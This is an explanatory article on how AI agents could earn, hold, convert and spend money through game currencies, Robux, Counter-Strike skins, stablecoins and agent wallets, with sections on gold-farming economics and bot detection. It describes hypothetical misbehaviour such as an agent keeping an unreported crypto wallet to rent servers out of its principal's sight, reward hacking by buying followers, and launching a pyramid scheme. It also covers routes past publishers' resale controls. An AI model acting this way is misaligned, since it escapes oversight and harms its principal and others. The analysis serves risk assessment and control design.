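# How AI agents could obtain real money through game currencies, gift cards, crypto and gig platforms, and how to limit it

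## What it means for an AI agent to obtain money

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or a wallet. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who answers for it. An agent that can browse and type can, in principle, do many of the things people do online for money, such as playing games for items that other players will buy, trading cryptocurrency, reselling gift cards or taking small paid jobs. Each of these produces something spendable, but the routes and the checks on them differ. Banks and shops are interested because agents have begun to pay for things, and AI safety researchers are interested because money lets an agent do more, good or bad.

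### From a game item to a purchase

Suppose a woman has an agent play an online role-playing game overnight, and by morning its character has won a rare sword. She has not made any money yet. For the sword to pay for something outside the game, such as a month's server rent, its value has to go through four steps: earning, holding, converting and spending.

A sword in a game has a price because other players want one and cannot easily get it. *Gaming the System*, a 2019 article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, applies the same test to swords, armour and game gold, which is whether people trade them for government-issued money, regardless of what they do inside the game. Game gold is a virtual currency, meaning digital units that serve as money in some setting without being legal tender. The sums can be large. Linden Lab, the developer of the virtual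 world Second Life, estimated that transactions there totalled $3.2 billion over the ten years to 2013.

Until the agent sells the sword, it sits in a game account that the game's publisher can close. Most stores of value have a company in this position, such as the bank behind a current account, but a self-custodied cryptocurrency wallet has none. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls what is in it. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can obtain an address on a blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs. A program can generate these keys, so an agent can hold value there without giving a name or getting a company's consent.

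Converting the sword means finding a buyer who will pay with something from outside the game. Virtual value is convertible if people can exchange it for ordinary money, with or without the issuer's permission. Second Life users can officially exchange Linden Dollars for ordinary money. Other publishers forbid such sales, but players make them anyway on outside sites such as PlayerAuctions. This is called real-money trading.

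When an agent sells a game item such as a sword, the form of payment matters as well as the price. A shop's own gift card is closed-loop value, which the holder can spend only with the issuer or named merchants. A prepaid card on a network such as Visa's is open-loop value, which the holder can spend wherever merchants accept that network. The buyer might instead send a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer can often freeze it. Cash-out is the step that turns virtual value into ordinary money or something that can be spent like it. The agent cashes out if it sells the sword for dollars or an open-loop card, but not if it swaps the sword for game gold.

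Spending requires a payment rail, a system that moves value between holders, such as a card network, a blockchain or a game's marketplace. The server company in this example probably takes cards. Some sellers take stablecoins directly from software. Marino and Juels describe x402, an open standard that lets a website charge an agent for each request. Other purchases need no cash-out. According to OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance*, customers can redeem a gift card to add funds to a balance, which can cover all or part of a purchase. An agent that needed AI services could spend such closed-loop value without converting it to dollars, so counting only conversions would miss some of what agents can do with virtual value.

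A business uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customer is, before or while serving them. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require certain businesses, such as banks, to identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious ones. These businesses are called obliged entities. Since 2018 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standard, has called on states to regulate businesses that exchange virtual currencies too. RUSI reported that in 2019 Linden Lab told all Second Life users to register with its subsidiary Tilia, a licensed money service business that has to verify its customers. AML duties apply only to steps in which an obliged entity takes part.

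### Whose money it is

People who talk about agents "making money" often conflate three situations that carry different risks. An agent may spend its principal's money, earn money that goes into its principal's account, or control funds that no person directs.

When a man asks his agent to buy running shoes, the agent spends his money. With the wallet described in Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, he is notified of the agent's request and must approve it before the agent receives a one-time card, which can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. The agent may still order the wrong size, or a fraudulent web page may direct it to a fraudulent seller. But the loss falls on a known person, who can take it up with his card company, and the card cannot be used for a second purchase. Fortune (2026) reported on a product with looser controls, MoonPay's PayBox wallet. The user fills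 it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and the user's Claude or ChatGPT agent can then pay merchants from it, with losses limited to the balance.

If the buyer of the sword pays into the woman's bank account, the agent has earned money for its principal. Companies already advertise something close to this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among the uses of its assistants, helping to build a website for a side business and then looking for leads as the business grows. The money is easy to trace, since the bank knows the account holder. The danger is in how the agent gets the money, and much of that danger falls on other people. An agent told to bring in revenue might break a game's rules, spam strangers or mislead customers. Its principal profits from this, and so has less reason to check what it did than a man who is paying for shoes. Marino and Juels imagine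 an agent with access to cryptocurrency that is told to increase its holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme. Still, if the principal collects the proceeds, a publisher can ban them or a victim can sue them.

Suppose the agent takes payment for the sword in a stablecoin, at an address whose key it generated and never reported to the woman, and rents the server with the proceeds. No person approved the purchase, and perhaps no person knows about it. Marino and Juels worry that in such cases there may be nobody to act against. If the agent also runs on a decentralised network with no single operator, they argue, there might be no way to take it down and no clear way to confiscate its funds or prosecute anyone. Their claim that nobody can ever freeze a blockchain account holds for Bitcoin but goes too far for stablecoins, whose issuers can often freeze the tokens at an address. They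 do accept that governments can sometimes exert control at exchanges and other points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money.

Real examples are harder to classify than invented ones. The most famous is Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. In 2024, by Marino and Juels' account, the agent promoted the token until its own holding was worth over $1 million. Whether it controlled that money depends on who else held the key to the wallet. If a person can move the funds or overrule the agent, that person directs the funds, even if they rarely step in. Money can also end up with nobody in charge of it even if the agent does nothing wrong, for example when someone sets up a trading agent with its own wallet and then dies or forgets about it.

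### Why money matters for safety

An AI agent, like a person, can use money to get what it lacks. It can rent computing power, buy services from companies, and hire people for tasks that require physical work or a signature. Writers on AI safety call a goal "instrumental" when an agent pursues it as a means to some final goal. They expect getting money and other resources to be a common instrumental goal, because more resources make nearly every final goal easier to reach. Marino and Juels repeat the field's standard example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if the machine doesn't value money for its own sake, it has a reason to get money because it can buy wire to make more paperclips.

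An agent might also seek money without any long-term plan, because paying is the quickest way to satisfy a badly worded instruction. If a firm tells its agent to increase a social media account's follower count, the agent can do so by buying followers. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. Marino and Juels see a risk that cryptocurrency will become a frequent target of reward hacking, since money offers a shortcut to so many common objectives.

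METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could replicate itself. A copy needs a computer to run on, and somebody has to pay for it. Marino and Juels would count access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, because anyone who can acquire it can easily exchange it for goods and services.

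Their argument is about what would help an agent with large aims. It does not show that any particular model has such aims, and an agent booking a restaurant table has no obvious use for savings. Experiments are needed to find out how often models seek money that their tasks do not require. Even if they rarely do, there is a practical reason to pay attention to money. Nobody can list every harmful plan in advance, but many would involve paying someone, and a control on payments applies to all of those at once.

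### Ordinary shopping by agents

Most payments that agents make are probably much more ordinary than this. A person tells the agent what they want and pays with a card in their own name. The evidence for this is the size and very fast growth of the consumer products, rather than a count of payments by type.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, presenting it as an agent for everyone (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026), and the number was over 11 million by 9 November (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). Under an agreement with the e-commerce platform Shopify, Muse users can pay at stores that run on it (Albu, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, 2026). Demand was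 high enough that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. For now, Muse must ask the shopper to approve every purchase individually, even at shops where the account is already linked and a card is on file, according to an assurance from Meta cited in GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

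OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also dates from September 2026 and at first came with a $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own. This makes the user a principal in the plainest sense.

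OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet for payments on 13 November, initially only for US subscribers to the more expensive plan. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once, and a dot can then help with purchases. Before the wallet charges a card, the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The wallet charges the card through a payment token, which replaces the card's number and security code, and keeps a record. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) emphasises that the agent pays without access to the actual card details. A dot that is tricked therefore has no card number to reveal.

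The Muse figures count accounts, and many account holders may never let the agent buy anything. In the week of the Muse launch, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Even so, the consumer side looks much larger than the blockchain side, where Marino and Juels cite a 2024 estimate of up to 1 million agents. The two figures measure different things at different dates, so only their rough proportion is useful.

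Users may not always approve every purchase. OpenAI expects them eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they set beforehand on spending, categories or periods, and Stripe plans similar controls. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described a similar deal in June, under which users would set spending caps and merchant restrictions while Visa handled fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. A budget approved in advance is still the principal's money, but the principal learns of a bad purchase only after the agent has made it.

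Some sellers have restricted AI agents. Steele reported that Amazon blocked Muse from its shop almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced limits in November on agents' access to its digital platforms, including access through travel agencies. OpenAI wants websites to avoid blocking agents inadvertently, and payment and risk systems to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. This is harder for a shop than keeping bots out, because it has to determine which agents have the cardholder's consent.

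## When in-game currency and items become real money

A sword that an AI agent wins overnight could be worth a month's server rent in one game and no real money in another. Its value depends partly on how much other players want it, and partly on whether the publisher lets players trade items and withdraw money. Some publishers pay cash for their own currency. Others run a marketplace where sellers can spend their proceeds only on the platform, or tie each purchase to a single account.

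Convertibility is a matter of degree. A game currency is highly convertible if its holder can quickly turn most of its value into real money, and no company can block the sale or require the seller to identify themselves. Hardly any game currency meets all of these conditions, and different currencies fail different ones.

### Who sets the price and who can stop the sale

Second Life and Roblox both have an official cash-out. In Second Life, users sell Linden Dollars to one another on an exchange run by Linden Lab, so the price changes with demand. The company's subsidiary Tilia verifies users' identities. In 2019 this requirement prompted 47 pages of discussion on the official forum, by RUSI's count, and some users worried that cashing out would become more complicated. Linden Lab itself had by then been registered as a money service business for at least several years, so it had apparently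 concluded long before that US anti-money-laundering rules applied to it.

Roblox, a platform on which users build games for each other, averages 123 million daily users (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox dives into the details on its RDC*). Creators who earn its currency, Robux, can sell their earnings back to the company through the Developer Exchange, or DevEx. Roblox sets the price, normally $0.0038 per earned Robux, and pays only creators who have at least 30,000 earned Robux, so the smallest payout at that rate is $114. Creators must provide a legal name, a payment method and a US tax form, and Roblox may verify their identity if the names do not match. Roblox reviews every request, pays at most once a calendar month, and has discretion over which Robux count as earned.

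An agent has no legal name or tax status, so a person or company has to collect the money. Checks on legal name and tax status apply to that payee, so they would not reveal that an agent had built the game.

On Steam, Valve's online game store, players can sell items to each other through the Steam Community Market at prices they choose. Valve takes a cut and adds the rest to the seller's Steam balance, which can buy games and more items but cannot be withdrawn. Valve can stop a sale or lock an account. It has less need than Roblox to know who sellers are, because it never sends them money. A $50 Steam balance is of little use to an agent that wants to rent a server, though it would be useful to a principal who already planned to buy a $50 game.

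Skins for Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike, which change how a weapon looks, are easier to turn into money because players can transfer them to each other. A buyer pays on an outside site, such as the Chinese platform NetEase Buff, and the seller sends the skin through Steam. Buyers and sellers set the price. Valve can see the transfer but usually not the payment, so a sale looks much like a gift. Valve does not recognise transfers outside Steam, according to *CS2 Skin Market Crash* (2025). It can also change or remove skins at any time. Whether anyone identifies the seller depends on the outside site and its payment processors.

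Publishers and marketplaces have had limited success in stopping such sales. eBay announced in 2007 that it would clamp down on listings of game items that broke publishers' rules, but RUSI found several other English-language sites still offering them twelve years later. *Video Games Might Matter for Terrorist Financing* (Klein, 2024) argues that publishers can often do little about sales outside the game because the traders are anonymous.

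A Counter-Strike key is much harder to sell. Players pay Valve $2.49 plus tax for one, according to God is Geek's *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Alleged Illegal Loot Box Gambling* (2026), and use it to open a sealed case with a random item inside. Keys bought since October 2019 cannot be moved to another account. For these keys, Valve sets the only price, and there are no transfers to block or sellers to identify.

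Players can still get around this restriction. They can't trade the key, but they can often trade the skin inside the case, so they can turn a key into something saleable by gambling on what the case contains. They can also sell the whole account by handing over the login. RUSI suggested that publishers could spot such handovers by looking for changes in playing patterns or internet addresses, but said it was debatable whether this would be necessary or proportionate.

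A company can also move its currency from one design towards another, as Roblox did in 2026. In April, it let users send Robux directly to each other for the first time (Roblox, 2026). The sender must subscribe to a paid plan, Roblox Plus, and users need a parent's approval to send or receive Robux unless they have passed an age check as adults. Players had previously given each other Robux through "donation games", where the giver bought a pass that the recipient had put on sale. In May, Roblox announced that it would end sales of passes across different games from the 29th. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that donation games would not be exempt and would have to switch to the new transfers, which would be limited to 500 Robux a day and 1,000 a month.

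The monthly limit is worth about $10 at the price players pay. The change also affects who can cash out, because Robux from selling a pass can count as earned, but Robux a player receives in a transfer never do. Roblox's *Robux transfers* explains that when a player makes a transfer inside a game, 90% goes to the recipient and 10% to the game, and only the game's 10% is eligible for DevEx. The recipient can now spend the gift on Roblox but cannot exchange it for dollars there.

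### How much of the money comes back

The recovery share is the cash received at the end divided by the cash paid at the start. It is a product with one factor for each fee and one for the gap between the buying and selling price:

recovery share = (1 − first fee) × (1 − second fee) × … × (cash-out price ÷ purchase price)

Modest fees become expensive over several sales because the shares left after each fee multiply. Three sales in a row with a 10% fee each leave about 73% of the money, even if the price never changes.

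Suppose a Roblox player spends $9.99 on Robux and uses all of it to buy a pass, which unlocks something in a game. On the web or with a gift card, $9.99 buys 1,000 Robux, according to Roblox's *Users can enjoy up to 25% more Robux*. Roblox keeps a 30% marketplace fee, a figure that Gamersberg's *Roblox DevEx Calculator* gives, so the creator receives 700. At $0.0038 each, these are worth $2.66. The calculation is

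0.70 × (0.0038 ÷ 0.00999) ≈ 0.27

so about 27% of the player's money reaches the creator. The price gap does more damage than the fee, since Roblox sells a Robux for about one cent and buys it back for 0.38 cents.

The share depends on how the player bought the Robux and on who the player is. Before Roblox introduced the bonus for web and gift card purchases, $9.99 bought 800 Robux. Pro Game Guides' *How to Buy Robux Safely in 2026* still recommends those two methods because some platform stores give fewer Robux for the money. On 8 June 2026, Roblox raised the cash-out rate by 42%, to $0.0054 per Robux, for spending in eligible games by US players who have passed an age check as adults (Roblox, 2026).

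| Robux bought for $9.99 | Payout at the standard rate | Payout at the US adult rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (web or gift card) | $2.66 (27%) | $3.78 (38%) |
| 800 (without the bonus) | $2.13 (21%) | $3.02 (30%) |

These results are close to an older estimate from Fortune (2024), which put developers' share at roughly 30%. Fortune also described a separate scheme for games bought with ordinary money, in which developers get 50% of the price if a game costs at least $9.99 and 70% if it costs at least $49.99. A creator who can get people to pay dollars up front therefore keeps a much larger share than one who sells passes for Robux.

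The same formula applies to skins, but buyers do not know the selling price when they pay. Someone who bought a knife skin for 20,000 yuan and sold it for 12,300 would recover 61.5% before fees. If the price had risen, the seller could have recovered more than 100%, which cannot happen with Robux as long as Roblox sells them for more than it pays for them. The share is zero for a key that the buyer cannot sell.

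### Earned value and bought value

The Roblox figures are for money that passes from a player to a creator. A player can't use DevEx to cash out Robux he bought, or Robux from gift cards, subscriptions, transfers or the resale of items, because Roblox excludes them. If he tried to get around this by posing as a customer of his own game, he would lose 73% of the money at the standard rate, even if Roblox didn't notice.

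Someone who earned currency or items made no cash payment to recover, so the recovery share is the wrong measure for them. A creator with 30,000 earned Robux gets $114 whether players paid one cent or two for each, and she profits if earning them cost her less than that. The same is true of an agent that plays for currency, as bots have long done, and its costs are mostly computing power and whatever the game charges. An earner may still profit at an exchange rate so poor that a buyer would lose heavily.

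A thief who pays with someone else's card can profit even if he resells what he bought at a steep discount, because he has spent almost none of his own money. Low resale prices discourage people who want to move their own money through a game, but they are a weak defence against payment fraud.

Roblox also limits DevEx payouts to people who make things that others use, such as games, avatar items and tools for other creators. Winning or trading items does not qualify, so the agent with the sword would have to make something people wanted to use, such as a game, before it could cash out there.

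A few Roblox creators earn millions. The Chinese games site 3DM, in *罗布乐思披露创作者收入数据* (2026), reported figures that Roblox released at its developer conference in September. Creators received about $1.7 billion in the past year, and the top ten averaged $65.7 million each in the 12 months to 30 June. The top 1,000 averaged $1.4 million, or roughly four-fifths of the total between them. But the median income among the more than 42,000 creators in DevEx was about $1,500, and that excludes everyone who never joined the programme. An agent that produced an ordinary Roblox game would probably earn very little.

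### The evidence on fraud and laundering

Writers on crime in games often conflate payment fraud and money laundering. In payment fraud, a thief uses a stolen card to buy game items and sells them for cash. In money laundering, a criminal who already has money passes it through a game to hide where it came from. A thief who resells the items may be doing both, but good evidence of card fraud does not show that drug traffickers or terrorists move their income through games.

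Valve's 2019 restriction on Counter-Strike keys is the clearest case of a publisher changing its rules because of crime. Until then, players could resell keys, which were a convenient store of value because they were identical and had a known shop price. Valve's announcement, quoted in bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale*, said that most key trades had once been between legitimate customers, but that "worldwide fraud networks" had recently begun using keys to liquidate their gains. Valve believed that nearly all keys being bought and then traded or sold now came from fraud. It made new keys untradable but let players continue trading existing ones.

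Engadget (2019) pointed out that Valve offered no proof, which is a fair objection to "nearly all" because nobody outside the company can check that proportion. The basic claim is still credible because Valve could see both the purchases and the trades, and it gave up its cut of future key resales to stop the trades.

Security companies described similar fraud elsewhere at about the same time. RUSI cites research by Sixgill, which found criminals buying V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency, with stolen card details and selling them at a discount on the dark web and social media. Kromtech reported on a group that automated the process. It used stolen cards to create large numbers of Apple accounts, bought items in mobile games such as Clash of Clans, and resold them on outside sites. RUSI observes that this is essentially the same as buying any other product with a stolen card, and that the payment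 company is mainly responsible for catching it.

The theft of players' accounts is also well documented. The security company FireEye alleged that a Chinese group, APT41, generated tens of millions of dollars' worth of one game's currency in less than three hours. FireEye inferred from the theft that the group had "most likely sold and laundered" the currency. RUSI also describes two American men who stole money from their employers and spent it on the mobile game Game of War. One of them spent $1 million of the $4.8 million he stole. Both men admitted their crimes, but they were spending the money on a hobby and had no plan to get it back.

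People who talk about laundering through games usually mean a different scheme. A criminal buys game currency with dirty money and gives it to an accomplice's character, and the accomplice sells it for clean money in another country. RUSI found this easy to imagine but knew of no confirmed case. Its best evidence was a 2013 study by the cybersecurity researcher Jean-Loup Richet, who found anonymous users discussing such methods on hacker forums.

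In PC Gamer's *How microtransactions and in-game currencies can be used to launder money*, Richet says that most of the people involved are petty criminals and that there are much easier ways to launder money. He could not measure how common laundering through games was. He also says that each exchange takes a commission, so a criminal who adds exchanges to hide the trail loses more of the money. PC Gamer concluded that "massive MMO crime rings are likely just fiction" (an MMO is an online game with very many players).

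Richet thought it almost impossible to launder a million dollars through World of Warcraft, because even $10,000 would have bought an astronomical amount of gold. That argument is weaker now, since a single Counter-Strike knife skin can sell for well over $1,000. Large sums could therefore move in relatively few trades, but this shows only that such laundering is feasible.

Klein takes the opposite view from Richet and writes that money laundering in games "is not a hypothetical risk". His most specific evidence is that Roblox identified 311 accounts with suspicious behaviour. Some had spent more than $1,000 on items that passed repeatedly between the same buyer and seller, or between two accounts that seemed to belong to one person. This looks like laundering, but it might also be card fraud or price manipulation, and 311 accounts is a tiny number for a platform of Roblox's size. Klein also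 says that criminals have "allegedly" laundered money through the games he lists, and that there is little evidence of terrorists doing so.

Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund (2026) make stronger claims with less support in a more recent paper, also called *Gaming the System*, written for UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. They describe a "laundering loop" in which criminals buy tokens with illicit funds, trade them inside a game and cash out through developers or outside markets. They also describe criminals buying loot boxes, whose contents are random, and reselling any valuable items. But they name no case of either method, and their footnotes on these methods mostly cite articles and commentary, including Klein's. Their main figure is that Roblox and Fortnite together take in nearly $10 billion a year through virtual currencies. This is an estimate of the platforms'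 revenue, almost all of it presumably from ordinary players, and doesn't measure how much money criminals launder. They concede that extremist groups' experiments with game currency and digital collectibles are "not yet actualized".

The shortage of cases could mean that there is little laundering through games, or that few people are looking for it. Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund are right that game companies have no general duty to report suspicious transactions, and Richet thought the method was fairly safe for launderers because so few officials investigated it. Still, there is no reliable baseline for arguing that AI agents will make the problem worse. The evidence of card fraud is much better and gives publishers a practical reason to restrict resale whether or not agents are involved.

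### How a publisher can change what an item is worth

On 22 October 2025, Valve updated Counter-Strike 2 to let players exchange Covert-grade skins for knives and gloves, which had been among the game's rarest and most expensive items. Players could not trade the new knives and gloves at first. According to Dust2.us' *CS2 skins market craters $1.7 billion after October 22nd update*, Valve soon released a patch that let owners sell them, and knife prices collapsed. Prices of the skins that players could exchange for knives rose sharply.

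Outlook Respawn's *CS2 Skin Market Loses $1.7 Billion in Value After Valve Update* (2025) put the whole market's loss at 29% of its value, or about $1.7 billion, which implies a total of nearly $6 billion before the update. *CS2 Skin Market Crash* put the loss higher, at $2 billion between 23 and 26 October. Such totals multiply recent prices by the number of items in existence, and owners could never have sold everything at those prices. Individual owners' losses were still real. *CS2 Skin Market Crash* found no sign that anyone, even the largest outside trading sites, had known about the change beforehand. Five days after the update, Valve had made no comment beyond the patch notes.

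Prices partly recovered. The Young Reporter (2025) interviewed John Liu, a 20-year-old player who was following the price of one type of Butterfly knife on NetEase Buff. The knife had once reached 20,000 yuan, and in November it had climbed back to 12,300 yuan (about $1,700). Liu said the experience had made him reconsider treating games as an investment.

Valve brought this about by making knives easier to get, without confiscating any or closing any accounts. A publisher can likewise devalue a currency by handing out more of it, or a sword by adding a better one. An agent that kept its savings in game items would depend on the decisions of a company that owed it nothing and might not know it existed. Game items are therefore a less worrying way for agents to build up funds out of human sight than a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, which no single company can devalue with a software update.

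A New York lawsuit may soon limit how Valve runs its market. On 25 February 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve over the loot boxes in Counter-Strike 2, Team Fortress 2 and Dota 2, according to the Associated Press's *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying 'loot boxes' promote gambling* (2026). In the complaint, she calls Valve's way of making money from free games "gambling", according to CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that James relies on the New York constitution's ban on gambling and two sections of the state's criminal law, and that much of her 49-page complaint describes how the loot boxes and resale markets work.

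James argues that players pay for a chance at something with real-world value, and that argument is stronger the easier it is to sell a skin for money. Regulators disagree on which sales should count. RUSI reported in 2019 that Britain's Gambling Commission seemed to treat game items as worth money only if players could sell them for cash on a marketplace owned by the game's developer or distributor. That would exclude sites such as NetEase Buff. If James wins, Valve could stop selling random items or bind skins to the accounts that unbox them, as it did with keys. Binding skins would stop both people and agents from turning Counter-Strike skins into cash, unless they sold the whole account.

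## Automated play for profit

Gold farming means producing game currency, items or services to sell to other players. Some gold farmers play by hand, while others run bots, programs that play in a person's place. Bots usually follow a script, such as walking a set route, killing the monsters on it and picking up what they drop. People have run bots for money for about twenty years, far longer than AI agents have existed, so there is evidence on what bots earn and how publishers stop them.

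### How large gold farming became

*Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) reports that players were paying each other for items in text-based games by 1987. The trade grew quickly after 1998, when the South Korean company NCSoft launched Lineage, an online role-playing game. By 2001, South Korean internet café owners were turning their cafés into gold farms, and US traders soon began outsourcing the work to countries with lower wages. Most of the work ended up in China.

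Heeks's best guess was that gold farming earned $500 million a year and employed 400,000 people. He thought revenue could be anywhere from $200 million to more than $1 billion, and employment could be as low as 150,000. His employment figure is roughly an average of other people's estimates, most of which came with no explanation.

Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011), in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a study for the World Bank's infoDev programme, used player surveys instead. They multiplied the number of paying players (121 million) by the share who bought from unofficial sellers (about a quarter) and by the average amount each of those buyers spent in a year. They estimated total spending at $3.0 billion for 2009, six times Heeks's figure, but put the number of people who played for a living at only about 100,000.

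Their total seems to be wrong. They list average spending as $369 in rich countries and $87.50 elsewhere, but their sum for Europe, North America and Japan works only with $87.50. With $369, the world total would be about $4.9 billion. The lower figure may still be closer to the truth, since Heeks cites survey data that put Western buyers' spending at about $45 a year. Gold farming was clearly worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and probably billions, but nobody measured it well.

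One industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bots produced half of the game currency on sale, people playing by hand produced 30%, and hackers stole the other 20%. By that estimate, bot farms took in about $835 million in 2009. A bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a manual one. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist assumed that bot farms spent 3% of their revenue on players' wages, compared with 33% for manual farms. This saving explains why bots spread.

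### The Lineage case

In August 2011, police in Seoul announced that they had broken up a group that hired about 30 North Korean programmers to attack South Korean online games, including Lineage. The programmers worked from northern China. *Seoul Warns of Latest North Korean Threat* (Choe, 2011) reported that, according to the police, the programmers' software breached the games' servers and let dozens of unmanned computers play around the clock. The group exchanged the points these computers earned for cash on sites where players buy upgrades for their characters.

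The police said the organisers made $6 million in just under two years and gave 55% of it to the programmers. Each programmer had to send at least $500 a month to the government in Pyongyang, or about $15,000 a month for the whole team. North Korea's state media called the accusation "groundless slander", according to AFP's *N. Korea blasts South over game site hacking claims* (2011).

It is unclear how much of the $6 million came from playing. AFP described the scheme as the theft of prize points, while Game Developer reported that the group sold about 12,000 copies of its auto-play software. Governance Now's *Police bust online gang using North Korean hackers* likewise says that the five people arrested faced charges of creating and distributing illegal programs. Some of the money therefore came from people who bought the software to run bots themselves. If the 55% figure is right, the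 programmers received about $3.3 million, so the group's largest expense was paying skilled people to write and maintain the software.

### When a bot pays for itself

A bot's owner pays for an account, runs the bot until the publisher bans it, and sells what it collects. The expected profit from one account is

profit = (v − c)L − a

where v is hourly sales after fees, c is the hourly running cost, L is the expected number of hours before a ban, and a is the cost of the account. The owner breaks even when L equals a ÷ (v − c). If c is higher than v, the owner loses money every hour and a longer life only makes the loss bigger.

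The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are based on a bot that sells $0.50 worth of currency an hour and an account that costs $15.

| Running cost per hour | Hours needed to break even | Profit if the account lasts 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (a script) | 33 | $75 |
| $0.20 | 50 | $45 |
| $0.40 | 150 | $5 |
| $1.00 (an AI agent) | never | −$115 |

A publisher can make the script unprofitable by shortening L or raising a. It would have to ban the account within 33 hours of play, or make an account that lasts 200 hours cost more than $90. In a free game, where a is close to zero, the script makes a profit almost from the first hour.

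Raising the price of a new account has drawbacks. Honest players pay the higher price too, and gold farmers can buy stolen accounts instead. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist found that stolen accounts were much cheaper than new ones but might not last as long. A publisher also has mixed motives for banning paid accounts, because it sells the replacements. Gold farms treated new accounts as a normal business cost.

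In practice, v falls when bots are profitable, because more people run them and the extra currency pushes down its price. If anyone can run the script in the table and accounts last 200 hours, the price should fall until hourly sales only just cover costs, at about $0.05 + $15 ÷ 200, or 12.5 cents. Cheap scripts therefore make repetitive play unprofitable for AI agents that cost more to run. An agent that cost 20 cents an hour would have made money at the original price but would lose money at this one.

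Figures from Lineage suggest that real earnings were this low. *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016) used NCSoft's own records. The monthly subscription was $25, worth about 6 million units of game gold, and a bot earned at most 50,000 units an hour. It therefore had to run for at least 120 hours a month to cover the subscription, earning at most 21 cents an hour before electricity and hardware. That was still worthwhile for an owner whose bots ran almost nonstop.

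Lee and colleagues also found an exception on a newly opened server, where players had not yet built up much gold and it sold for at least ten times the usual price. Many bots appeared there that each played for less than ten hours a week. At that price a bot could earn about $2 an hour, enough to pay for an AI agent costing $1. The price fell as the server's economy grew, so the opportunity was temporary.

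### Bots in crypto games

In a play-to-earn game, players receive cryptocurrency tokens that the developer allows them to sell on an exchange, so a bot's owner doesn't need an illicit buyer. The developer can ban the bot's account but usually cannot take back tokens that have already left the game. Both factors should make bots more attractive.

The best-known example is Axie Infinity, in which players battle with digital creatures and earn a token called Smooth Love Potion. Its developer, Sky Mavis, prohibits bots. At the height of the game's popularity in 2021, a new player had to own three of the creatures, which could cost hundreds of dollars, a high price by the standards of online games. But the token's price fell from more than 30 cents in mid-2021 to less than one cent about a year later. A fall that large would cut the illustrative bot's 50 cents an hour to less than 2 cents, and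 even the script would lose money.

There are few trustworthy counts of bots in these games. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell bot detection, which benefit if the problem looks large. Wallets on a blockchain are easy to count, but one person can own hundreds, so the number of wallets is a poor measure of how many people are playing.

### How publishers detect bots

The most profitable way to farm gold is usually to repeat the same few actions for as long as possible. Lee and colleagues found that most banned characters in three NCSoft games, Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul, had been playing for more than 130 hours a week. Bot owners could easily get around a limit on hours once they knew it, so the researchers measured repetition instead.

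Their method divides a character's activity into five-minute periods and counts how often each type of event occurs in each one, such as a kill or a trade. It reduces each set of counts to a single number, its cosine similarity to a list of ones, which describes how evenly the activity is spread across the types. It then calculates the standard deviation of these numbers over a week, σ, and a self-similarity score:

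H = 1 − σ/2

A character that does the same mix of things in every period has a σ of zero and a score of 1. A person who fights, chats, trades and explores has a more varied week and a lower score. Someone who hardly plays can also get a high score, so the final program combined the score with other information, including the character's level, playing time and number of trades.

To label characters for the test, NCSoft's staff watched players while invisible to them. A character counted as a bot or a human only if every observer agreed. The tests used 260 to 346 characters per game, about half of them bots. The researchers reported accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With self-similarity alone, the program achieved 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the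 game, and the full program achieved 0.94 to 0.99.

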